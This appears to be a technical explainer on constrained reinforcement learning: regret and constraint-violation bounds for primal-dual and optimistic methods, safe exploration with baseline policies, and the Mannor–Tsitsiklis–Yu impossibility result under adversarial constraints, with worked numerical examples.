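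When the agent has to estimate its costs, this proof uses the same confidence intervals as the linear program. Step 2 also relies on the mean cost being fixed, because q* must be safe at the cost that λ_t multiplies. If the mean could change, q* might exceed the limit in the episodes when λ_t was high, and the sum of λ_t g_t·q* could grow in proportion to T. Primal-dual methods for adversarial constraints have to handle this term differently.

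### Error cancellation

The primal-dual proof bounds only signed sums, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so it does not rule out the oscillations in the earlier run of 1,000 fast/slow episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the optimistic linear program does not have this weakness.

How much this matters depends on where the agent learns. An engineer who trains in a simulator can deploy a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random, and the mixture's expected cost is close to or below the limit. An agent that learns on a real road has to drive with each policy in turn.

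Müller and colleagues tested whether the oscillations occur outside constructed examples. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made high-reward actions tend to do badly on the constraint, because independently drawn rewards and costs would rarely have conflicted. The standard primal-dual method repeatedly violated the constraint throughout the run. A larger step size made the oscillations faster but did not change their size. Because the problem was tiny and each method had only five runs, the result is evidence that the oscillations can persist, but not of how common they are.

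Efroni and colleagues had left open whether a primal-dual method could keep positive violation sublinear. Müller and colleagues proved in 2024 that it could. Later that year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues improved the rate to √T in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Both papers count only the positive part of the regret in each episode, so a high-reward unsafe episode cannot offset a low-reward one.

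| Method | Main work per episode | Regret and violation, up to logarithms | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic linear program (Efroni and colleagues) | Solve a linear program | √T | No |
| Standard primal-dual (Efroni and colleagues) | Evaluate a policy | √T | Yes |
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | Evaluate a policy | T^0.93 | No |
| Two-price primal-dual (Stradi and colleagues) | Evaluate a policy | √T | No |

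Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

r̄·q − λ(ḡ·q) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures its randomness, so this term rewards the agent for randomizing its actions. The λ² term penalizes large values of λ, and it shrinks λ by a factor of 1 − ητ in each episode's update. The parameter τ sets the strength of both terms.

The fast/slow example shows the effect if the agent plays its best response to λ in each episode. Without the extra terms, the agent always plays fast when λ is below 0.8 and always plays slow when λ is above it. With them, it plays fast with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.8 − λ)/τ)), which falls smoothly as λ rises. With τ = 0.1 and the earlier step size of η = 0.3, the agent settles within ten episodes on playing fast about 58% of the time. The extra terms reduce the positive violation over 1,000 episodes from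 251.5 to 79. However, they raise the cumulative violation from 3 to 79, because the agent now exceeds its limit by 0.077 in every episode. Müller and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulation, where the standard method did better on the signed measures.

A smaller τ reduces the remaining excess but makes the agent's response to λ more abrupt. With τ = 0.01, the swings return at η = 0.3. Reducing η to 0.05 removes them, and the positive violation is then about 24. In Müller and colleagues' theorem, both τ and η have to shrink as T grows, and η has to shrink much faster, which is why the rate is only T^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a rate of √T. Müller and colleagues consider their settings too cautious and got better results in simulation by tuning them by hand.

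The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues uses no extra terms. After each episode, it sets λ to 0 if the policy just played satisfies the constraint under optimistic cost estimates, and to (L+1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the Slater margin. Since λ* is at most L/ρ, the larger value more than cancels any gain from violating the constraint.

In the fast/slow example, the high penalty weight is 4. An agent that plays fast with probability p earns 0.2 + 0.8p while p is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 the penalty applies, and the value is 2.2 − 3.2p. The value now peaks at the best safe policy, p = 0.5, whereas with the constant weight of 0.8 all mixtures had the same value. An agent that played its best response to each weight would still jump between always fast and always slow, so the policy has to change in small steps. Stradi and colleagues use an existing policy-update method for adversarial rewards, which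 has low regret however the weights change.

With these penalties, no policy can have a higher penalized reward than the best safe policy, apart from estimation errors that add up to Õ(√T). The shortfall in each episode is therefore essentially non-negative, so shortfalls cannot cancel each other, and low total regret on penalized reward means that each one is small. The penalty per unit of violation also exceeds L/ρ by 1/ρ, so every unit of violation adds at least 1/ρ to the shortfall. This bounds the positive violation. The factor 1/ρ cancels, so the violation bound does not depend on the margin ρ, but the regret bound still grows like 1/ρ.

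The algorithm takes the margin ρ as an input, but the margin depends on costs that the agent has yet to learn. In the version of the example where fast costs +0.01 and slow −0.01, λ* is 40 and the true margin is 0.01. A designer who guessed a margin of 0.1 would set the high price to 20. At that price fast is worth 0.8 and slow 0.4, so the agent would learn to play fast all the time. Müller and colleagues' settings also depend on the margin.

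Müller and colleagues point out that a designer can keep most episodes within the limit by tightening it slightly. If the total excess over T episodes grows as √T, tightening the limit by T^(−1/4) leaves at most about T^(3/4) episodes over the original limit. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, tightening the limit by 0.1 leaves at most 1,000 unsafe episodes.

### Adversarial rewards and unknown limits

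Independent constraint costs are useful even if the rewards can change arbitrarily. The policy update in step 1 of the primal-dual proof is already designed for an objective that changes whenever λ_t does, so it can handle changing rewards as well. The regret bound therefore still holds.

The violation bound needs a different argument, because an agent that adapts to changing rewards can beat every fixed policy without breaking the limit. Its regret may then be far below zero, and R_T + λV_T ≤ 2C√T no longer bounds V_T. Proofs can instead show that λ stays bounded, because a large λ shifts the policy update toward policies with slack, and the slack lowers λ again. Qiu and colleagues published a primal-dual method for adversarial rewards in 2020, but Stradi and colleagues note that its guarantee covers only the signed violation.

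Positive violation is harder to control because the optimistic linear program does not work with adversarial rewards. Suppose two safe actions alternate, with one earning 1 while the other earns 0, and the agent always picks the one with the higher total so far. With an unlucky start, it picks the action that earns 0 in every round, while sticking to either action would have earned about T/2 over T rounds.

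The algorithm that Zuo and Stradi build on keeps the optimistic constraint but moves the policy only a small step towards the actions that did well in the latest episode. It then returns to the nearest occupancy measure that satisfies the constraint. Under bandit feedback, it also divides each observed loss by roughly the probability of visiting that state-action pair, to compensate for episodes in which the agent did not observe the loss. The best safe policy always satisfies the optimistic constraint, so the agent can compete with it while the cost estimates improve. However, the agent has to solve a convex optimisation problem in every episode.

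The limit itself may be unknown. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug whose safe dose nobody yet knows. In their model, the agent sees a noisy value of the limit along with each reward and cost. They prove Õ(√T) bounds on regret and cumulative violation, the same rate as with a known limit.

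When the constraints are independent noisy draws, subtracting the noisy limit from the noisy cost gives another noisy cost with a fixed mean, and the agent can learn that mean by averaging. The confidence intervals for the limit are wider because it can lie anywhere between 0 and L. The agent can use either end of its interval. The strict end reduces violations but increases regret, and early in learning it may be so strict that no policy satisfies it.

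Zuo and He average only the most recent observations, using a window that grows with the number of episodes, so that the estimate can follow a changing limit. If the limit drops from 1 to 0.5 after episode 500, the average over all 1,000 episodes is 0.75, while the average over the last 500 is 0.5. However, their theorem about the estimator assumes a single fixed mean, so it shows that discarding old data does little harm when the limit stays the same but does not bound the error after a change.

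### How many episodes does it take?

Another way to measure learning is by the number of episodes an agent needs before it can return a good policy. This number is the sample complexity. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, determine it for two goals. In both, the returned policy must earn within ε of the best safe policy's reward. With S states, A actions and one constraint, the number of episodes is

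Õ(SAL³/ε²) if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and

Õ(SAL⁵/(ε²ρ²)) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, so for large problems a constraint adds almost nothing to the number of episodes if small violations are acceptable. Forbidding violations multiplies the figure by L²/ρ². With ten steps per episode, this factor is 100 for a margin of 1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.1.

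A rough calculation explains the factor. To ensure that the returned policy is safe despite estimation errors, the agent tightens the limit by some amount Δ. This can lower its reward by up to λ*Δ, which is at most LΔ/ρ. To keep this loss below ε, the agent must set Δ to about ερ/L and estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε by ερ/L in the first figure gives the second.

Liu and colleagues also use a primal-dual method, but in theirs the oscillations do no harm. In each episode, the agent runs many rounds of updates on its current model of the task and then plays a mixture of the resulting policies, so the oscillations occur during the computation. The agent updates the model only when its number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, which happens at most about 20 times for each pair and step over a million episodes. Because there are so few versions of the model,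 the proof can cover all of them without making the confidence intervals much wider.

These figures are growth rates that leave out large constants. For example, the algorithm multiplies its main confidence width by about 51. The lower bound that matches the second figure comes from a related model with discounted rewards and no fixed episode length. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows its rewards and costs and must learn only the transitions, although Liu and colleagues state that it extends easily to unknown rewards and costs. The guarantee of no violation applies only to the policy the agent returns at the end, so the agent may exceed the limit in the episodes it uses to find that policy.

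## Can the agent stay within its constraints in every episode while it learns?

An agent that relies on optimistic cost estimates keeps its total excess small, but it may be slightly over its limit in nearly every episode. When the cost stands for collisions or drug doses, a designer may want the agent to stay within the limit from the first episode on. Theorists call this a hard constraint, although some also use the term for any bound on positive violation. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, define an algorithm as safe if the expected cost of its policy is within the limit in all T episodes.

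The algorithms below are safe with high probability. With a small probability δ, the agent's confidence intervals are wrong, and it may then break the limit many times. The limit applies to expected cost, so even a safe agent's actual cost in an episode can exceed it.

Papers on hard constraints usually give each step a cost between 0 and 1 and limit the expected total over an episode to c. A policy's expected total cost then lies between 0 and L, the number of steps in an episode.

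### Why the agent needs a safe policy to start from

Suppose an episode has one step and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. One of two actions has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0.4, but the agent does not know which is which. Its first policy must give at least one action a probability of 0.5 or more. If that action is the one with cost 1, the expected cost is at least 0.7. So no first policy is safe in both cases, even though a safe policy exists in each. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within the constraints in every episode and achieve sublinear regret, even in problems with a single state.

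Theorists therefore assume that the agent starts with a baseline, a policy whose expected cost is known to be at most β, where β < c. The baseline's margin, d = c − β, must be positive because a baseline exactly at the limit leaves no slack for trying a policy whose expected cost might exceed c.

Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For example, an advertising program can decline to bid. In other applications, the designer has to establish β by testing. If tests of a driving policy show only that its cost is between 0.3 and 0.9, the designer has to set β to 0.9. With a limit of 1, the margin d is then only 0.1 even if the policy's true cost is much lower, so a small d can reflect poor information rather than a risky baseline.

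### Mixing an uncertain policy with a safe one

Stradi and colleagues call their safe algorithm S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search). The agent starts each episode with a candidate policy, which it found using optimistic cost estimates and the small-step updates for adversarial rewards. A search that relies on optimism alone can select unsafe policies, a problem that an earlier safe algorithm, *DOPE* (2021), already addressed.

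The agent therefore computes a pessimistic bound w on the candidate's expected cost. For each state-action pair, it multiplies the upper end of the cost's confidence interval by the highest probability with which the candidate might visit the pair, given what the agent knows about the transitions. The bound w is the sum of these products over all pairs, capped at L.

If w is at most c, the agent plays the candidate. Otherwise, it plays the baseline for the whole episode with probability

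p = (w − c)/(w − β),

and the candidate with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of this mixture is at most pβ + (1 − p)w, and the rule picks the p that makes this expression equal to c. If there are several constraints, the agent uses the largest p that any of them requires.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the baseline's cost is 0.6. If w = 1.4, the agent plays the baseline with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the bound on the mixture's cost is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1. After more observations, w might fall to 1.1, and the agent then needs to play the baseline with probability only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Once w is at most 1, the agent no longer needs the baseline.

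In the first episode, the agent has no data, so w = L. With ten steps, p is 9/9.4, or about 96%. The agent can try an unknown policy the other 4% of the time, because the mixture would stay within the limit even if that policy incurred the maximum cost at every step.

The safety proof does not involve the rewards, so they can be adversarial. But it averages over the random choice between the two policies, so when w = 1.4, the agent may spend half its episodes following a policy that exceeds the limit. A fleet operator who wanted every policy on the road to meet the limit by itself would have to wait until w fell to 1.

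Two algorithms for stochastic rewards do wait in this way. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, in which the agent plays only the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between β and c. The agent then solves a linear program with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, which has the same two phases but adds a smaller allowance for errors in the estimated transitions. This makes its main regret term about 32 times smaller than OptPess-LP's when there are 100 states and each episode has ten steps.

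The waiting phase lasts on the order of 1/d² episodes, because the agent has to estimate the baseline's cost to within about d. Yu and colleagues also ran DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes on a problem with three states and 30 steps per episode. It did not violate the constraint in any of five runs, and it had lower regret than DOPE. This agrees with the theorem, but the problem was too small to show how the method would perform on a realistic one.

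### How much reward does safety cost?

S-OPS loses reward mainly in the episodes when it plays the baseline, so its regret depends on how often it does that. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

p·d = (1 − p)(w − c).

The agent chose the candidate because its optimistic cost is within the limit, so the possible excess w − c is at most the uncertainty in the candidate's cost. The factor 1 − p is the probability that the agent plays the candidate and so reduces this uncertainty. Summed over all episodes, the right-hand side is at most the total confidence width along the paths the agent takes, which is Õ(√T), as for the optimistic linear program. Dividing by d shows that the agent plays the baseline in at most Õ(√T/d) episodes.

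The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret bound of order √T/d² for margins below 1. It replaced the factor 1 − p in each episode with its lower bound, d/L. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi kept the factor and improved the bound to Õ(√T/d) without changing the algorithm.

With a small margin, the agent still has to play the baseline often. If w exceeds the limit by 0.1, the agent plays the baseline 20% of the time when the baseline's margin is 0.4, and 91% of the time when the margin is 0.01.

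#### Searching for a safer baseline

The baseline's margin d may be much smaller than the Slater margin ρ, the largest margin of any policy. For example, an advertising program might start with last year's bidding policy, which spends 99% of the budget, although a more cautious policy would spend only half.

Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), searches for a more cautious baseline before it tries to earn reward. The agent uses optimistic estimates to find the policy that might have the largest margin and to compute an upper bound on ρ. It then uses pessimistic estimates to compute a lower bound on that policy's margin. It tests the policy by mixing it with the original baseline under the same rule as S-OPS, so the search is safe too. Once the lower bound reaches half the upper bound, the policy's margin must be at least ρ/2, and the agent runs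 S-OPS with this policy as its baseline. If the original baseline already has a margin of at least half the upper bound, the agent keeps that baseline.

The length of the search follows from the gap between the two bounds. Each time the agent tries a new policy, the gap is more than ρ/2, or the search would already have ended. After n trials, the gaps add up to at most about √n, so n is at most of order 1/ρ². Before each trial, the agent plays the baseline in about gap/d episodes on average. Adding these up gives about √n/d, or 1/(dρ), episodes in total. The regret of MA-OPS is therefore

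Õ(√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)).

With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, the bound is 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 for S-OPS and 1,000/0.5 + 1/0.005 = 2,200 for MA-OPS. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

These figures show only the effect of the margins. The bound on the search length also contains the factor L²|X|²|A|, where |X| counts a separate copy of each state for every step. With ten steps, 100 such states and ten actions, this factor is ten million, so the bound is two billion episodes. The search could be much shorter in practice, but Zuo and Stradi report no simulations.

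#### Lower bounds

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve how this bound depends on T, d and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. The proof covers Slater margins of up to 1/8, so it does not apply to the example with ρ = 0.5. It uses problems with one state, one step, three actions and a limit of 0.5.

The term √T/ρ arises in the following example. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of either 0.5 or 0.5 + ε, where ε = 1/(8√T). The other two actions give a reward of 0.5, and the more cautious of them has a cost of 0.5 − ρ. The agent needs about 1/ε² = 64T observations to tell which cost the best action has, which is more than it gets in T episodes. To be safe in both cases, it must play the other actions with a total probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every episode. With a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, this probability is 0.12%, and the lost reward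 adds up to about 620.

To see where the term 1/(dρ) comes from, suppose the baseline earns 0 and the other two actions earn 1. One of them costs 0.5 − ρ and the other 0.5 + 2ρ, but the agent does not know which. If it plays them equally often, their average cost is 0.5 + ρ/2. The agent must play the baseline often enough to offset the excess, so it can play the other two with a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). When d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is at most one episode in six. Finding out which action is safe takes on the order of 1/ρ² trials. The agent averages at most about 2d/ρ trials per episode, so it needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.

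Stradi and colleagues had already proved that any algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T, even if it is not perfectly safe, must have regret of order √T/ρ in some problem. Their optimistic method SV-OPS (Sublinear Violation Optimistic Policy Search) allows a violation of order √T and has a regret bound that does not depend on ρ. When the margin ρ is small, even a modest improvement in safety over the optimistic methods can therefore mean losing much more reward.

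### What if no safe policy is known?

Without a known baseline, the agent may break its limit early but can keep its total positive violation below a bound that does not grow with T. Stradi and colleagues achieve this with CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), which assumes only that some policy has a positive margin.

CV-OPS starts by running two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the constraint costs, while the other shifts the weights towards the constraints that those policies violate most. They stop once the total slack is larger than chance and learning errors could explain. A policy that randomly picks one of the policies played so far then has a margin of at least ρ/2, with high probability. The agent uses this policy as the baseline for S-OPS and commits no further violations.

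The violation bound does not depend on T, but it grows as 1/ρ⁴ and has a very large constant. With ten steps per episode, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the length of the initial search is more than eight billion episodes. Stradi and colleagues note that the 1/ρ⁴ would become 1/ρ² if the policy-learning algorithm had a regret bound without a logarithmic factor in T.

Liu and colleagues consider an agent that is given how far some policy stays below the constraint limit, but not the policy itself. Their primal-dual algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit in episode t by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√t. Over T episodes, the tightening adds up to about √T, enough to offset the learning errors. The cumulative violation therefore stays below a constant, but this is a signed sum in which episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, and the agent still breaks the limit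 in early episodes.

The table shows how the bounds grow with T for margins below 1, leaving out logarithms and other factors.

| What the agent knows at the start | Algorithm | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy with margin d | OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | None |
| A policy with margin d | S-OPS | √T/d | None |
| A policy with margin d | MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | None |
| That some policy has margin d | OptPess-PrimalDual | √T/d + 1/d² | Constant, signed |
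| That some policy has a positive margin | CV-OPS | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴, positive |
| That some policy satisfies the constraint | SV-OPS | √T | √T, positive |

### Costs that can jump

All these guarantees require stochastic constraints, because the agent computes w from past episodes. Suppose the limit is 1 and w has fallen to 0.95 for a policy that costs 0.9, so S-OPS always plays that policy. If the policy's cost then jumps to 1.5, the agent exceeds the limit by 0.5 in the next episode, before it has observed the change. The baseline's cost may jump too, and then mixing it in does not make the agent safe.

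To be safe against every possible sequence of costs, the agent would need a baseline known in advance to cost at most β in every episode. It would also have to keep w at L permanently, because any other policy might incur the maximum cost in the next episode. With ten-step episodes, a limit of 1 and β = 0.6, it could then play other policies at most about 4% of the time. If a better policy existed, the agent's regret would grow in proportion to T, however much it had learned about that policy.

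## Why can no algorithm have both low regret and low violation under adversarial constraints?

An agent that has to be safe under every possible sequence of costs can hardly ever leave its baseline policy. A weaker goal is to allow some unsafe episodes but keep both regret and cumulative violation growing more slowly than T. Several algorithms achieve this under stochastic constraints, with regret and violation of order √T. Under adversarial constraints, no algorithm can achieve it against the average-feasible benchmark, which is the best fixed policy whose average cost over all T episodes is at most 0. This is because how much risk the agent should take in early episodes depends on the costs of later ones, which it has not yet seen.

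### Two worlds with the same first half

A constructed example with one state, one step per episode and two actions is enough to show the problem. "Safe" always has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. "Risky" always has a reward of 1, and it costs +1 in each of the first T/2 episodes. Its cost in the remaining episodes depends on which of two worlds the learner is in:

- **World A:** the cost of risky drops to −1.
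- **World B:** the cost of risky stays at +1.

In world A, the risky action has an average constraint value of 0, so the benchmark is to always play it, which gives a total reward of T. In world B, its average constraint value is +1, so the benchmark is to always play the safe action, which gives a total reward of 0.

Let x be the share of first-half episodes in which the learner plays risky, or the expected share if the learner randomises. Both worlds produce the same rewards and costs up to the halfway point, so x must be the same in both.

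In world A, the learner earns xT/2 in the first half and at most T/2 in the second. Its regret is therefore at least

T − xT/2 − T/2 = (1 − x)T/2.

In world B, the learner's cumulative violation is xT/2 at the halfway point. Neither action ever has a negative cost in that world, so the violation cannot decrease later and its final value is at least xT/2. The two lower bounds add up to T/2, so at least one is T/4 or more. For 10,000 episodes, the bounds are as follows.

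| Share of risky in the first half | Regret in world A, at least | Violation in world B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 |

A total of √T would be only 100. Running for longer does not help, because the lower bound grows in proportion to T.

The learner can fail even if it knows T, sees the full cost function after every episode, and knows that A and B are the only possible worlds. It still cannot tell during the first half which world it is in. The adversary does not need to react to the learner, since both cost sequences can be fixed in advance. The example could not arise under stochastic constraints, because the costs in the first half would then be evidence about the costs in the second.

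### The theorem of Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2006) proved in *Online Learning with Constraints* that learners face this kind of limit in repeated games. Later papers usually cite the full version, *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009). One of their examples is a wireless transmitter that has to get as many messages through as possible while keeping its average power below a threshold. The power it needs depends on other users and the state of the channel, and it cannot predict either.

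The model is a repeated game between the learner and an opponent called Nature, which stands for everything the learner does not control. In each round, both choose an action at the same time, and the two actions determine the learner's reward and cost. The learner knows the reward and cost for every pair of actions but cannot predict what Nature will do. The learner's long-run average cost must not exceed a limit.

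Their counterexample has two actions for each side and a limit of 0. With names for the actions, the game is:

| | Nature plays calm | Nature plays rough |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays bold** | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost +1 |
| **Learner plays cautious** | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

This game is a CMDP with one state and one step per episode, in which Nature picks one of two pairs of reward and cost functions each episode. An algorithm that worked for all CMDPs would have to work for this game.

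#### The reward-in-hindsight

Suppose the learner knew in advance that a share f of the rounds would be rough, and had to choose one fixed policy for every round. If it plays bold with probability p, its average reward is p − (1 − p)f and its average cost is 2pf − 1. Both rise with p, so the learner should make p as large as the constraint allows.

When f is at most 1/2, the learner can always play bold, because the calm rounds offset the rough ones. When f is larger, the constraint requires p to be at most 1/(2f). Substituting this into the reward gives

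r\*(f) = 1 if f ≤ 1/2, and

r\*(f) = 1/2 + 1/(2f) − f if f > 1/2.

Mannor and colleagues call this function the reward-in-hindsight. It falls from 1 at f = 1/2 to about 0.42 at f = 3/4 and to 0 at f = 1, where the learner has to play bold and cautious equally often. The average-feasible benchmark earns r\*(f) per episode, since the average rewards and costs depend only on f. A learner with sublinear regret and violation would have an average reward approaching r\*(f) and an average cost approaching 0 or less.

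#### Nature's strategy

Nature can prevent this by repeating two steps:

1. Play rough for at least one round, and continue until the learner's share of bold over all rounds so far is 3/4 or less.
2. Play calm for as many rounds as the rough phase just lasted, then go back to step 1.

A learner that satisfies the constraint cannot keep Nature in step 1 forever. If every round from some point on were rough, bold would have a cost of +1 and cautious a cost of −1, so the learner would eventually have to reduce its share of bold to about 1/2. Before reaching 1/2, the share would fall past 3/4, and Nature would switch to calm.

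At the end of each calm phase, exactly half of the rounds so far have been rough. The benchmark could then have played bold throughout, so r\* = 1. The learner has earned less, because it played cautious in at least a quarter of the rounds before the calm phase began.

To see how much less, let n be the number of rounds up to the end of a rough phase and N the number up to the end of the calm phase that follows. The calm phase is as long as the preceding rough phase, which lasted at most n rounds, so N is at most 2n. The learner has played bold at most 3n/4 times before the calm phase and at most N − n times during it. The total is at most

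3n/4 + (N − n) = N − n/4 ≤ 7N/8.

Bold earns 1 and cautious never earns more than 0, so the learner's average reward is at most 7/8 at the end of every calm phase. The number of calm phases is unlimited, so however long the game lasts, the learner keeps falling short of the benchmark by an average of at least 1/8 per round.

For example, suppose the learner plays bold for 75 rounds, all of them rough, and then plays cautious for 25 rounds to bring its average cost down. It has now played bold in 3/4 of the rounds, and its average cost is +0.5. Nature then plays calm for 100 rounds. Even if the learner plays bold in all of them, it earns only 75 − 25 + 100 = 150 in total. Always playing bold would have earned 200, and the costs would have cancelled exactly. But if the learner had kept playing bold, Nature would have kept playing rough, and the learner's average cost would have stayed at +1.

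### Why a strictly safe action does not help

Many proofs for constrained learning assume a positive Slater margin, which means that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The theorem holds even when this margin is as large as possible. In the game above, cautious has a cost of −1 whatever Nature does, and costs cannot go lower. The learner can always offset its past violation by playing cautious, but it gives up reward each time.

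The two-world example still works if safe has some slack, say a cost of −0.5 in every episode of both worlds. In world B, the learner can then play risky in up to two-thirds of the first half and still meet the constraint by always playing safe in the second half. But if it turns out to be in world A, it has missed at least a third of the first half's reward. A learner that guarantees low violation in world B therefore has regret of at least about T/6 in world A.

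*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) constructs a harder pair of worlds. The safe action again has slack in every round, but in world B the slack nearly disappears after the halfway point, so the learner can no longer make up for earlier violations. In world A, risky earns 1 in each round of the first half and nothing afterwards. With an initial slack of 0.5, a learner that guarantees low violation can play risky in only about a third of the first half. It therefore earns about T/6 in world A, while the benchmark earns T/2.

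### The shape of the benchmark

James Hannan showed in 1957 that without constraints, a learner can achieve sublinear regret against every sequence of rewards, so arbitrary rewards alone do not cause this difficulty. Adding a constraint changes the shape of the reward-in-hindsight.

Without a constraint, each fixed action's average reward is a straight-line function of f, and the reward-in-hindsight is the highest of these lines at each f. It is therefore convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose Nature plays one long phase with few rough rounds and then an equally long phase with many. A learner that earns the reward-in-hindsight within each phase earns the average of the two values overall. This average is the height of the midpoint of the segment joining the two phases' points on the graph, so it is at least the reward-in-hindsight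 for the two phases together.

In the game, r\* is not convex. It equals 1 when every round is calm and 0 when every round is rough, so a learner that does as well as possible within each phase averages 0.5 over a calm phase and a rough phase of equal length. But r\*(1/2) is 1, because in the benchmark the slack from the calm phase offsets the violation from playing bold in the rough one.

Mannor and colleagues therefore propose a lower target, the closed convex hull of r\*. This is the highest continuous convex function that never exceeds r\*. In the game, it is the straight line 1 − f.

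| Share of rough rounds | Reward-in-hindsight | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

They prove that a learner can always attain the convex hull. In the long run, the learner's average reward is at least the hull's value at Nature's actual frequencies, and its average cost is within the limit. The proof allows any number of constraints, but it assumes that for every mixture of actions Nature might play, the learner has some response that satisfies them all. Without this assumption, Nature could keep playing a mixture that makes violation unavoidable.

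The hull's value is at least the reward the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and it is higher when Nature's choices are less harmful than that. In the game, the guaranteed reward is 0, but a learner that attains the hull earns 0.75 if a quarter of the rounds are rough.

### Why the learner cannot do better with one constraint

With a single constraint, no learner can attain a continuous function that exceeds the convex hull at any point. The proof depends on the order in which Nature plays its phases.

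Suppose Nature plays calm for 100 rounds and then rough for 100. A learner that always plays bold builds up 100 units of slack in the calm phase and uses it all in the rough phase. It earns 200 and satisfies the constraint, so it matches the benchmark. If the rough phase comes first, the learner starts with no slack. To be within the limit after 100 rounds, it has to play bold and cautious equally often, which earns nothing. It can then earn at most 100 in the calm phase, so its average over all 200 rounds is at most 0.5, which is the hull's value.

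In a general game, Nature first plays the phases in which slightly loosening the limit would increase the learner's reward most. This increase is the shadow price of cost in that phase. Loosening the limit by 0.1 raises the learner's best average reward by 0.1 in a rough phase, but not at all in a calm phase, where the learner can already play bold all the time.

Under this order, the learner gains nothing by staying below the limit in an early phase in order to exceed it in a later one, because each unit of cost yields at least as much reward early on as it does later. The learner therefore does best by satisfying the constraint within each phase, and its average reward is then the average of r\* over the phases. Nature can choose phases that bring this average arbitrarily close to the convex hull.

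The argument holds even if the learner knows the order and length of the phases in advance, as long as its average cost is within the limit at every switch. A learner that exceeded the limit at a switch and made up for it later would still violate the long-run constraint, because Nature repeats the phases at ever greater lengths and the excess would keep recurring.

With two constraints, each has its own shadow price, and a phase with a high price for one may have a low price for the other, so Nature has no obvious order in which to play the phases. Mannor and colleagues left open whether a learner could exceed the convex hull in that case. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) gives a more general method that can exceed the hull when the learner has several kinds of reward to control, but not when there is only one.

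### How a learner can attain the convex hull

#### Approachability

The proof that the hull is attainable uses David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games with several payoffs at once. In the bold and cautious game, each round produces a point whose three coordinates are the reward, the cost, and a 1 if the round was rough or a 0 if it was calm. The average of these points gives the learner's average reward, its average cost and the share f of rough rounds. The learner succeeds if this average point moves into the target set of all points with a cost of at most 0 and a reward of at least 1 − f.

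By Blackwell's theorem, the learner can force the average into a closed convex set whatever Nature does if and only if, for every mixture of Nature's actions, the learner has a response whose expected point lies in the set. The target set meets this condition because, when Nature plays rough with probability f, the best safe policy has a cost of at most 0 and a reward of r\*(f), which is at least 1 − f.

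The same response would pass the test if the target were r\* itself, but then the target set would not be convex and the theorem would not apply. In a calm phase, the learner's best safe policy produces the point (1, −1, 0), and in a rough phase it produces (0, 0, 1). Both points are in the target set, but their midpoint, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), is not, because its reward is only half of r\*(1/2).

In Blackwell's strategy, the learner finds the point in the target set closest to the current average, then chooses a mixed action that moves the average towards the set in expectation, whichever action Nature takes. In a large game, the closest point can be hard to find because the learner would need an explicit description of the convex hull.

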